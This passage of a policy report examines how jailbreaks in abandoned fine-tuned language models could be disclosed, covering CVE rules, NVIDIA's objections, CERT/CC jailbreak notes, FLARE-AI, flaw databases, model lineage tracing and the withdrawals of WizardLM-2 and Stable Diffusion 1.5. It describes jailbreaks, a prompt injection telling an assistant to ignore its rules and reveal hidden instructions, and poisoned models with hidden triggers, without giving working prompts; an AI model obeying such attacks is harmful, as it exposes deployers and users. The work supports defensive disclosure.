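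According to the 2020 explanation, an ID is also expected to help users upgrade to a supported product, but the chat model has no official successor. A volunteer might publish a repaired copy, but a slightly different jailbreak could still work on it. Rule 4.2.8 lets a CNA treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability, with either a new ID or the old one, and with a model this could happen repeatedly.

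### One ID or many across a family of models

A jailbreak that works on the chat model may also work on its base model, other fine-tuned versions and quantised copies of all of them. Under Rule 4.1.9, CNAs are to consider whether vulnerabilities are independently fixable, which roughly means that someone could repair one without repairing the other. Rule 4.2.13 covers a single vulnerability that affects several products. If the products are vulnerable because they share code, the CNA must assign only one ID. If they don't share the code, or the CNA isn't sure, it should assign different IDs.

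These rules work well for a faulty software library. Thousands of programs may contain a copy, and each needs an update, but the faulty lines are the same everywhere and so is the correction. Weights are not code in this sense. Fine-tuning can change every number in the file a little, so two related models may have the same weakness without having a single identical weight. The likely results differ with how somebody made the derivative:

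| Model affected by the jailbreak | What it shares with the base model | Likely result under rule 4.2.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy of the base | The same weights at lower precision | The base model's ID |
| Fine-tune made with an adapter | The original weights, plus a small add-on | The base model's ID, unless the adapter caused the weakness |
| Fine-tune with all weights retrained | Similar weights, perhaps none identical | Unclear |
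| Fine-tune whose base resists the jailbreak | Similar weights, but not the weakness | Its own ID |
| Model from an unrelated base | Perhaps only similar training methods | Its own ID |

The repair experiments don't settle the unclear case. Bhardwaj and colleagues reused safety vectors across fine-tunes, which suggests a common fault, while Arazzi and colleagues found almost unrelated corrections, which suggests separate ones. Somebody has to test the models in a particular family to find out which is true, because a CNA can't tell by comparing files, as it could with copied code.

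The advice for doubtful cases doesn't help much either. A CNA should assign one ID if it is unsure whether two issues are independently fixable (rule 4.2.12), but two if it is unsure whether two products share code (rule 4.2.13). It could easily have both doubts about a family of models.

Giving every derivative its own CVE ID would be unworkable, because Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 150,000 derivatives. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), the whole CVE list had about 327,000 records earlier in the year. A single jailbreak affecting all the Qwen derivatives could therefore lengthen the list by almost half.

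A single record with several products looks more practical. The rules let a CNA mark a product as "unknown" when it suspects a problem but nobody has investigated, and this status can be permanent. The record could list the base model as "affected" and its known derivatives as "unknown" until someone tests them. But it would probably miss many derivatives that don't name their parent model.

Sharing an ID would also hide the chat model's unsupported status from its users. The "unsupported-when-assigned" tag is required only when every product in a record is unsupported, so a shared record wouldn't need it if the developer still maintains the base model. A deployer could read that a fix exists without realising that nobody will make one for the chat model.

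### NVIDIA's case against IDs for models

NVIDIA, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that most requests for a CVE ID for a model are misdirected. For each request, it would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case.

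NVIDIA compares a model with a database behind a website. If the website passes a visitor's text to the database without checking it, an attacker can extract private data. The database has worked as designed, so programmers repair the website. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model has likewise applied its weights as trained, and that the application around it has failed to detect or limit hostile input.

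NVIDIA's best argument is on the second question. IDs exist so that people can find and fix particular weaknesses, and every language model is open to jailbreaks. An ID for each model would not help a deployer choose between models or provide a patched version to install, and it would add to the records that security teams have to read. For a malicious file that runs code when loaded, NVIDIA would assign the ID to the loading software. The ID for the 2025 PyTorch flaw was assigned this way, as was the more recent CVE-2026-80047, which CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes as a flaw in the Transformers library.

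The database comparison is less convincing. A program with a bug also does exactly what its code specifies, but people still call the bug a fault because the programmer intended something else. Developers train an aligned chat model to judge whether a request is harmful, which a database isn't supposed to do, so a jailbreak defeats part of the model's design. Whether that violates a security property is still unclear, for the reasons in rules 4.1.2 and 4.1.6.

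NVIDIA's emphasis on weaknesses that people can fix also goes further than the rules, which recommend an ID even when no fix exists. And some jailbreaks work on only one model. If the uploader's fine-tuning removed a refusal that the base model still has, deployers who saw the ID could return to the base model or choose another fine-tune.

Assigning the ID to the application doesn't work well for an abandoned model. Thousands of deployers may have built applications on it, and each would be a separate product. Many would be internal company tools, for which rule 4.2.10 advises against assigning IDs. The model on the hub may be the only public product these applications have in common.

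NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models. An attacker can add harmful examples to the training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. NVIDIA accepts that such weights may deserve an ID because people can track them as a distinct object, though it thinks checking a model's origin is often a better remedy. Rule 4.1.8 likewise lets CNAs treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability.

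But the chat model's files are just as easy to track. They have a fixed address and a revision code, and nobody has changed them for 18 months. The poisoned model differs in that an attacker created its weakness deliberately, but a CNA may be unable to tell that from the weights.

The CVE Program's advisers lean towards NVIDIA's view. CVE Board (2025) minutes from January show that the Program's AI working group was drafting a position on AI-related IDs. Later minutes (CVE Board, 2025) show that by October the group had a draft playbook and stressed that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. That wording allows for exceptions, and the group doesn't appear to have published a final version of the playbook.

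### The case for IDs

After a July 2022 workshop organised by researchers at Georgetown and Stanford universities, Musser and colleagues wrote a report recommending that AI and security specialists experiment with extending existing processes, including CVE, to AI vulnerabilities. The participants thought AI flaws differed from software flaws, but not enough to justify a separate system. Daniel Rohrer, an NVIDIA vice-president, co-wrote the report, although not every co-author endorsed every recommendation.

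In the report, Musser and colleagues warned that retraining a model may be too expensive or may not work, and that attacks and protections may not carry over between locally fine-tuned versions. They expected organisations to rely more on mitigation than on repair. This weakens one common objection to IDs, because a deployer that can't get new weights can still install a filter if it knows about the problem.

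Publishing an ID also gives attackers a hint. Workshop participants discussed this but didn't agree. One thought flaws without a patch might need more secrecy, since disclosure makes an attack more likely. Another thought the opposite, because secrecy is meant to allow time for a patch, and if no patch is possible, users should hear about the flaw soon enough to protect themselves. For an abandoned model, the second argument seems stronger, at least if the researcher withholds the working prompt.

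Security companies have made a more practical case. Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, attributes uneven reporting and repair to the lack of a common standard for AI flaws. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* recommends bringing new AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program. Both companies sell security products, so they may profit from a wider system of identifiers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls jailbreaks the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability and argues for a standard way to describe their severity.

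A CVE ID could be especially useful for the chat model because it doesn't depend on the uploader. A hub or loading program could show a warning without an ID, or with a number from an AI flaw database. But a CVE ID would also appear in the tools that many companies already use to check their software.

### What companies and coordinators have done so far

OpenAI (2025), a CNA, published a CVE assignment policy on 20 November that excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. OpenAI asks people to report these through separate channels. It generally assigns CVE IDs to other flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that users have to act to resolve, but generally not to flaws on its own servers.

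OpenAI distributes the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and only users can replace the copies they have downloaded. A jailbreak in that model therefore resembles the flaws that normally get a CVE ID, except that the policy excludes it because of its subject. Under Rule 4.2.1, if a CNA has documented in advance that it will not assign an ID and the jailbreak is public, a Root must decide whether the jailbreak is a vulnerability. The Root could disagree with OpenAI.

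Many AI companies are no more receptive. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* found that 36% of AI vendors offered no disclosure channel. Jailbreaking was in scope in only 27% of cases, compared with 71% for prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that an AI application reads.

Prompt injection flaws get CVE IDs, but the records list applications as the affected products. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, which lists records for this type of weakness, includes one describing how an attacker could extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for software projects. A September 2026 record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes something closer to a jailbreak, in which users of a program called OpsTree REMS could tell its assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. The affected product is still the program,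 and the harm is that it discloses information its makers meant to keep hidden.

The oldest precedent is a flaw in a spam filter, Proofpoint Email Protection, which the US National Vulnerability Database describes in *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020). The product put scores from its machine-learning model in email headers. An attacker who collected enough scores could train a copy of the model and use it to write emails that the real filter would rate favourably. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of no other entry in the database that discussed a vulnerability in a machine-learning model.

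The record supports both sides. MITRE, a CNA, assigned an ID for an attack on a model's behaviour, though NVIDIA would count copying a model as a failure of the application. But the record names the email product, and customers could reduce the risk without retraining anything. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explained how to stop the scores from reaching outsiders. The company also disputed the danger, rating the flaw 3.7 out of 10 and explaining that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also used a second, newer detection engine. An abandoned model has no supplier to correct an exaggerated record or suggest protections.

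For jailbreaks, the closest precedent comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (January 2025) describes a jailbreak of one hosted model. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025, VU#667211) describes jailbreaks that affect several services. One worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the other on seven of them, with almost the same wording each time.

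CERT/CC had notified most of the companies on 6 March, seven weeks before it published its note. It rated the jailbreaks as "low severity on their own" but considered their wide reach a greater danger. DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. The note's vendor list has no statements from the other six companies, although the note reports that various vendors had responded and changed their services. The note lists no CVE ID.

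So a coordinator can describe a jailbreak publicly and give it a separate number without deciding whether it meets the CVE definition. It could publish a similar note about the chat model, but it would have to persuade each deployer to act, whereas the companies in the April note could change their hosted models for every user.

No CVE record appears to list a fine-tuned language model as affected by a jailbreak. One could exist unnoticed, because there are so many records and no reliable label for such cases. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had to build a system of AI agents to identify which records from 2021 to 2025 were about AI.

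### Abandoned projects and the CNAs of last resort

The chat model would probably depend on a CNA of last resort, and these have more work than they used to. At the CVE Program's forum on 30 July 2026, which dealt with vulnerabilities that AI tools discover, Daniel Larson of CISA described how such tools find flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign an ID. CNAs of last resort may have to decide with incomplete technical information. They rely on suppliers to check the findings, but an abandoned project may have no supplier, and other suppliers may be too busy to reply in time.

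Larson was talking about software, but a jailbreak report would join the same queue, and people would also argue about whether it belongs there. Participants in the forum's survey described large backlogs, duplicate reports and polished submissions that turned out to be wrong. A CNA under that pressure has little reason to spend days on a borderline case, and the advice to assign a CVE ID when in doubt applies only after a good-faith effort to decide.

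Larson also said that CNAs of last resort may need to transfer a record once someone identifies the responsible owner. This would suit an abandoned model that a volunteer eventually adopts. The forum's organisers had not planned to announce new policy, and the discussion ended without clear agreement on broader changes to the Program. The rules that took effect in August encourage CNAs to coordinate with each other before assigning IDs for public vulnerabilities, but they don't name anyone to check an abandoned product when its supplier can't.

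## Flaw reports and databases for AI models

A researcher who can't get a CVE ID for the chat model's jailbreak can report it in other ways. Since 2024, researchers have proposed disclosure procedures for all AI flaws, including those that don't count as security vulnerabilities, and one group has built a working report form. Public databases of AI model problems also exist. All of these could make the jailbreak known without the uploader's help, but none appears to track which derivatives share a flaw.

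### Disclosing flaws that are not vulnerabilities

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's "defined intent and scope". The intent is what the developer made the model to do. The scope sets limits on the intent and lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix in the next year. Both belong on the model card, so the same behaviour can be a flaw in one model and not in another. An image generator has a flaw if it is described on its card as making pictures suitable for children but produces violent ones. A successful jailbreak is unlikely to count as a flaw in a text model whose card includes a warning that it has no protections.

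The reporter submits sample inputs with outputs the model should not have produced. The vendor "or an authorized person" checks whether the samples support the report and whether the behaviour contradicts the card. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. The system keeps the samples from accepted reports and uses them to retest later versions automatically.

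People expect a model to make some mistakes, so the number of samples in a flaw report matters. A single output may be enough to show a flaw if the model should never produce anything like it. A claim that a model is biased needs a fair sample, and the panel can ask the vendor for data to check the claim.

Cattell and colleagues expect reporters and vendors to settle most cases without the panel. That may be optimistic, because companies disagree about what counts as a flaw. Among disclosure policies that addressed attacks such as poisoning a model's training data or copying the model, more than 80% accepted reports of them, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). But the travel company Skyscanner described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models".

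The procedure doesn't quite work for the chat model, because its uploader will neither accept nor reject the report, and reporters can appeal only a rejection. The panel could treat a long silence as a rejection, or the hub could name the "authorized person" who reviews reports for absent uploaders. The model card might also contain too little information. Cattell and colleagues consider even the card of Mistral's 2023 base model too sparse for their process, and a hobbyist's card may contain much less.

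Under the proposal, a purpose that a model's card doesn't mention would still come into scope if enough people used the model for it. The chat model's 40,000 monthly downloads might qualify it as a general assistant, which people would expect to refuse dangerous requests. But the proposal doesn't set a threshold, and download counts don't show what people use a model for.

Cattell and colleagues planned a trial for DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker convention, with detailed model cards and a panel to settle disputes. The plan relied on vendors to answer the reports, so it could not show what happens when nobody answers.

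### FLARE-AI: one report for several recipients

One vendor's procedure isn't enough to handle a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed standard report forms and a centre that would pass reports on to everyone affected. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues then built an open-source form that sends one report to several recipients (*FLARE-AI*, 2026).

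Researchers began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on the form for ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients said they needed to know whether a flaw was already public, but only CERT/CC and Google asked. Developers rarely passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so whoever found it had to fill in a form for each company.

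Most of the systems collected the name of the affected model but had no structured field for its version. This is a problem for a commercial model with several versions and a bigger problem for derivatives, because thousands of derivatives may include the base model's name in their own names.

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including 14 academics, nine people from AI developers and four from coordination bodies such as CERT/CC. Some security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had found. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. The finished form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those that are relevant given the earlier answers.

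It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve sexual abuse material depicting children, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the form stops the normal process and directs them to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The answers to the other two questions determine which of four kinds of report the person fills in. The chat model's jailbreak has caused no known harm, but someone could misuse it, so it would presumably become a vulnerability report. FLARE-AI uses "vulnerability" more loosely than the CVE Program does.

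FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients they choose from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model and the kind of flaw, converts the report to the format that some of them use, and sends it by email or directly to their systems. By default, it keeps no copy.

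The chat model's uploader is unlikely to be on the list, and wouldn't answer anyway. But the researcher could send the same report to the base model's developer, CERT/CC and AVID (one of the databases described below), which would save a good deal of work at the notification stage. None of these recipients has a list of the people who run the model, so they would still have to find a way to warn those users.

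Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning. They compare existing flaw report forms on almost 30 kinds of information. These include other models needed to reproduce a problem, but not file hashes or whether anyone still maintains the model. They have no results yet on whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### What the existing databases record

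The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts submissions from anyone. Each vulnerability has an identifier and a short description, and may have several reports attached. AVID sorts problems into security, ethics and performance. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, so the list seems to have stopped growing. That count leaves out the separate reports. Three people from AVID and its parent organisation took part in the FLARE-AI consultation, so the project was still active in 2025.

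The AI Incident Database collects reports of harmful events involving AI, mainly from the news, and groups the reports about each event into one entry. Its submission form also accepts hazards and vulnerabilities, but a jailbreak in a hobbyist's model would probably attract no press coverage until someone used it to do harm. The database was taking submissions in September 2025 and helped develop FLARE-AI, so it appears to be maintained.

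Cattell and colleagues observed in 2024 that neither database coordinated disclosure or gave vendors a way to reply. The FLARE-AI survey also found no process at either database for sharing reports with the other affected parties.

Protect AI's Insights DB, the source of the 16,977 flagged models discussed earlier, is far larger because software produces its entries. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it held 4 million scans of 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. The scans examine model files, so a jailbreak would not appear in the database. It is unclear how regularly Palo Alto Networks, its current host, scans new models or repeats old scans.

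None of the three appears to list the derivatives of an affected model, which Nguyen and colleagues had to find themselves.

### Identifying the exact model

Someone who runs a derivative model needs to know whether a flaw report is about their exact version. Software inventories often identify software by its package URL, a short standard name that includes the source. For a model on Hugging Face, the package URL contains the account, the model's name and, ideally, the commit hash of a particular revision.

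Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to make bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what a product contains, for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Every bill included a package URL to identify the model, probably because the tool could construct one from the model's address. The average completeness score was only 54 out of 100, and the part that draws on the model card averaged under 20% of its possible points. A database could therefore identify almost any model precisely but contain little information about what it is for or how its uploader trained it.

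A package URL also stops being useful when a file moves. *Spanner* (2026), a study of how to trace model lineage, tested a copy of the model MPT-7B from another account because the original was no longer on Hugging Face. A record should therefore also include a file hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The hash stays the same if someone renames the file or uploads it elsewhere, so a deployer can calculate the hash of a file downloaded two years ago and compare it with the one in the record.

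The hash changes completely if anyone alters the file, even slightly, so it can't connect a fine-tuned model to its parent. Each quantised version also needs its own hash, so the Mistral repository with twelve versions would need twelve.

### How often lineage is missing or wrong

To be useful for warning people who run derivatives of a flawed model, a database has to list those derivatives. Hugging Face's base_model tag lets uploaders name the model they started from, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the tag is optional and that nobody verifies it. Hugging Face once organised volunteers to suggest missing tags by hand.

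*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. Some of the other 70% were trained from scratch and have no parent to name. The hand check by Chen and colleagues, in which about a third of actual derivatives named no parent, is a better guide to how often this information is missing.

Estimates of how many models have a model card differ widely. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a card for 67% of models, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that more than 60% have none. An earlier analysis of over 800,000 models, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), found no card for at least 36%, and reached about 60% by adding models whose cards gave no useful information about the model they came from. The claim that more than 60% have no card may come from this combined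 figure.

The 2024 analysis estimated from a hand check of 500 cards that fewer than half of the informative ones named the model's immediate parent. Many named only the original base model. If the weakness came from a model in between, a search for that model would miss descendants whose cards name only the base model.

Some tags are doubtful. *Spanner* compared the weights of 101 models with those of their listed parents and found two that appeared unrelated. In a few other cases, the listed parent was a relative, but another model was much closer. Eight models from one project listed Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, as their parent, but their weights were almost identical to those of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version before that training. *Spanner* does not call these labels wrong. The difference matters for a safety report because a deployer who trusted the label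 would assume that the model started with trained refusals.

Comparing weights can also fill in missing lineage, and it no longer requires downloading the whole model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte model with 7 billion weights, and takes about two minutes. In their test it identified the correct parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. It also works on quantised files. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for similarity to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

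*Spanner* puts the cost of comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights at about $30, not counting downloads. At that rate, a hub could easily afford to check the listed parents of all 441,895 text-generation models on Hugging Face in November 2026, which would cost roughly $13,000 even if the models averaged 8 billion weights.

Neither method is conclusive. Both miss distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because the two models share no weights. modelDNA can't reliably tell a 4-bit copy from a lightly fine-tuned model. *Spanner* did not test its measure against people who deliberately disguise a model's origin, and the measure can't show which of two related models came first. A database would be more useful if it recorded whether each parent listing is based on the uploader's tag, a comparison of weights, or both.

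Knowing which base model a fine-tuned model came from helps with detecting and repairing flaws, as well as with warning people about them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that one method of detecting backdoors in a fine-tuned model works less well without the base model's weights. The repair experiments showed that most patches also require knowing the base model.

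### A status for each derivative

If a model descends from an affected one, its user knows only that they should test it. The software industry has a format for reporting whether a product is affected, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). A VEX statement names a product and a vulnerability and gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed, or under investigation. A company can use it to tell customers that its program contains a faulty library but never runs the faulty part, so they don't need to do anything.

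Longpre and colleagues intend FLARE-AI reports to work with VEX. They mention the statuses "exploited", "investigating" and "remediated", but omit "not affected", the one that would spare a deployer unnecessary work.

Most derivatives of an abandoned model would need another status, because nobody has tested them and "under investigation" would wrongly suggest that somebody is testing them. A CVE record can mark such a product as "unknown", but "untested" would be clearer to deployers.

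"Not affected" is also harder to establish for a model than for a program. A programmer can often show that a faulty function never runs, but a model may refuse a jailbreak nine times and comply on the tenth. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the jailbreak's success rate is about 3/n, or 1.5% after 200 failures. A shop with a few customers might accept that, but some attempts could succeed on a service that attackers try thousands of times. A record should therefore list a model as "not affected" only alongside the number of attempts and the settings used.

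The remaining fields are simpler. Deployers can't wait for new weights, so they need to know which protections work. They also need to know whether anyone still maintains the model, because if the notice lists only "no fix", they could expect one soon.

### A record for the chat model

Here is what a record for the hypothetical chat model could look like. All names, codes and test results are invented.

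| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected model | `pkg:huggingface/example-user/example-chat-7b@4f1c…` |
| File hash | SHA-256 `9b27…` for the weights file |
| Base model | Example-Base-7B-Chat, named by the uploader and confirmed by comparing weights |
| Problem | A jailbreak gets the model to give instructions for serious crimes |
| Test of this model | 71 of 100 attempts succeeded at the default settings |
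| Base model's status | Not affected in 200 attempts at the default settings |
| Quantised copy, 4-bit | Affected; 66 of 100 attempts succeeded; own address and hash listed |
| Quantised copy, 8-bit | Untested |
| Customer-service fine-tune of this model | Untested; lineage from the uploader's tag only |
| Protections | Switch to the base model, or filter requests and answers using the whole conversation |
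| Maintainer | No reply for 18 months; no fix expected |
| Method | Withheld; deployers can ask the coordinator for help with testing |
| Last reviewed | Date and name of the reviewer |

A deployer could act on this without seeing the jailbreak. Someone with the 4-bit copy would learn that it is affected and that the base model is a safer replacement, at least against this attack. The company with the customer-service model would learn that it needs to test that model.

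Somebody would have to update the record as people test more derivatives or upload repaired ones. A database could do this, but a hub could more easily find new derivatives and show the warning on their pages. Named testers should probably supply the status lines, because a false "not affected" could do more harm than no entry.

### Whether to publish a flaw nobody will fix

The main objection to recording a jailbreak in an unmaintained model is that the record would help attackers more than users. Users would have no patch to install, and most people who downloaded the model would never see the record, while attackers look for new weaknesses. Attackers would also learn from it that nobody is going to repair the model.

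Withholding the method reduces this danger, and security researchers already do this for software. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026), which looked for copies of known flaws in AI software, withheld the working attacks for unfixed cases and any identifiers that would help an attacker choose a target. A record for the chat model can leave out the prompt but has to name the model, or its users won't recognise it. An attacker can then download the model and search for the jailbreak on their own hardware. Withholding the prompt gives deployers more time if the jailbreak is unusual than if it is a variation on a familiar trick.

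The researcher could also warn deployers before publishing. Cattell and colleagues cite researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI, and waited the standard 90 days before publishing. When the uploader is absent, a waiting period helps only if somebody uses it to contact the people who run the model. A coordinator could find some of them by searching public code and hosted applications for the model's name, as Nguyen and colleagues did for flagged models, though this would miss private users. A warning to hundreds of strangers is unlikely to stay secret, so it too should leave out the prompt.

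Many jailbreaks are already public. Longpre and colleagues note that people often post them on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Tan and colleagues showed that jailbreaks developed on a public base model also tend to work on its fine-tuned versions, so an attacker may already have one that works. In such cases, attackers learn little from the record that they couldn't quickly find out themselves, and it may be the first warning that deployers receive. This argument doesn't apply to a new jailbreak that only one researcher knows.

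The objection also depends on who the attacker is. People who want harmful text for themselves gain almost nothing from a jailbreak, since they can download a model with its safeguards already removed. A jailbreak is more useful against a model that someone else runs, such as the shop's chatbot. The shop is also the one that can act on the record, by installing a filter or switching to the base model.

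On balance, the researcher should spend a short period warning the deployers who can be found, then publish the record without the prompt. The case for publishing is weakest if no filter or replacement model stops the jailbreak, because deployers could then do little except shut the model down, and those who never got the warning would face better-informed attackers.

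## WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5: models withdrawn by their publishers

A publisher who doesn't want to repair a flawed model can withdraw it. Microsoft researchers withdrew WizardLM-2, a language model, in April 2024, a few hours after releasing it. Runway, an AI company, withdrew the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, almost two years after its release. Other people put copies of both models back online, and many users now depend on those copies.

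### WizardLM-2 and the missed toxicity test

The WizardLM team at Microsoft Research Asia announced three WizardLM-2 models on 15 April 2024, according to the original model card, preserved in Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*. The largest had 141 billion weights and was a fine-tuned version of Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B.

The files were gone within hours. In a reply now on Hugging Face's *WizardLM* page, the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which was required for all new models. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again. Android Authority reproduces the same apology from X, dated 16 April. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every AI model before publication, according to a report by The Information quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The board tested whether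 models could carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content.

The team doesn't appear to have published the test results or released the model again. In July 2024 it was still promoting a paper on the method behind WizardLM-2. In June 2026 its Hugging Face account listed no public models.

Several people who had downloaded the files before the team deleted them uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove the model from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment.

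The team had released WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone copy, alter, sell and redistribute a work if they include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. This permission is irrevocable, so people who already had the files could keep sharing them after the official repository was deleted. Microsoft might have argued that its researchers had no authority to grant a licence before the safety board approved the release, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

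Checking whether the copies were genuine was harder. On 26 April, ethanc8 (2024) posted to GitHub a list of copies titled *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, and warned that they might not match the originals. The list also covered earlier WizardLM models, which the team seemed to have deleted as well.

### The toxicity test that a host arranged

OctoAI, a company that ran models for paying customers, had started offering WizardLM-2 just before the withdrawal. It kept the model online and had the testing company Vijil check it. The listing called the model "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because OctoAI planned to replace it with better fine-tunes as they appeared. A customer who knew only that name could easily have missed the news about WizardLM-2.

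Vijil's test used 9,900 prompts in nine categories, including insults, threats and sexual content. According to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, the model scored 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for the Mixtral base model. The base model is a weak comparison because nobody had trained it to behave as an assistant.

OctoAI also reported a score of 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older chat model. That score would make WizardLM-2 clearly safer, but the older model's category results average 98.5. The other two scores are simple averages of their category results, so the 92.93 is probably a mistake and the two chat models probably did about equally well.

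Only 50 of the prompts were adversarial attacks, the category closest to a jailbreak. WizardLM-2 failed two of them, while both Mixtral models passed all 50. The results are some evidence that WizardLM-2 rarely produced abusive text, but they are little help in judging its resistance to jailbreaks. OctoAI also had a commercial interest in a good score.

### WizardLM-2 copies in 2026

In July 2026 the main re-upload on Hugging Face had 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Its card still presents WizardLM-2 as a new Microsoft model and doesn't mention the missed test that led Microsoft to withdraw it. Someone has added benchmark results, so the card has more information about the model's abilities than the original did.

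A smaller version, with 7 billion weights, reached more people through Ollama, a program for running models locally. Ollama's *wizardlm2* page showed 308,300 downloads around January 2025, nine months after the upload. The count rose to 364,600 by about May 2025 and 615,400 by April 2026. The page has no notice of the withdrawal either.

Companies also kept running the large version for customers. In May 2026, Featherless offered the re-upload on its *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024) page. That month, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to companies that run models, listed the model on its *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page at $0.62 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). WizardLM-2 ranked 240th on the site by weekly use.

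No company has served WizardLM-2 through OpenRouter since 18 November 2026. OpenRouter gives no reason, but this was more than two and a half years after the model was withdrawn, so falling demand seems a likelier explanation than the missed toxicity test.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. The model built on earlier work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and Stability AI provided computing power, according to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024). Thorn is a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. The training images came from LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images curated by the non-profit LAION.

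In June 2023 Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that offenders were using the model to generate images of child sexual abuse. In December the Observatory published an investigation of the training data, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). It found many hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, as well as new ones that outside organisations then verified.

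According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers identified the abuse images without viewing them, mainly by comparing digital fingerprints of images with databases that child-protection organisations maintain. They reported the images' web addresses to centres in the United States and Canada, which began getting the source images removed.

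LAION took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024. The cleaned version could not repair Stable Diffusion 1.5, because its developers had already trained it on the old one. Thorn identified a second danger in the training data, which combined sexual images of adults with ordinary images of children. Removing the illegal images would not have fixed this.

In a passage of the report quoted by Courthouse News, Thiel also advised that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". The advice covered derivatives, most of which belonged to other people, so Runway could not have carried it out alone.

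### Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway removed it on Thursday 29 August 2024 and said the next day that it had planned to retire research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining. It did not give the training data as a reason. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported the statement alongside Thiel's call to withdraw "tainted models" from distribution.

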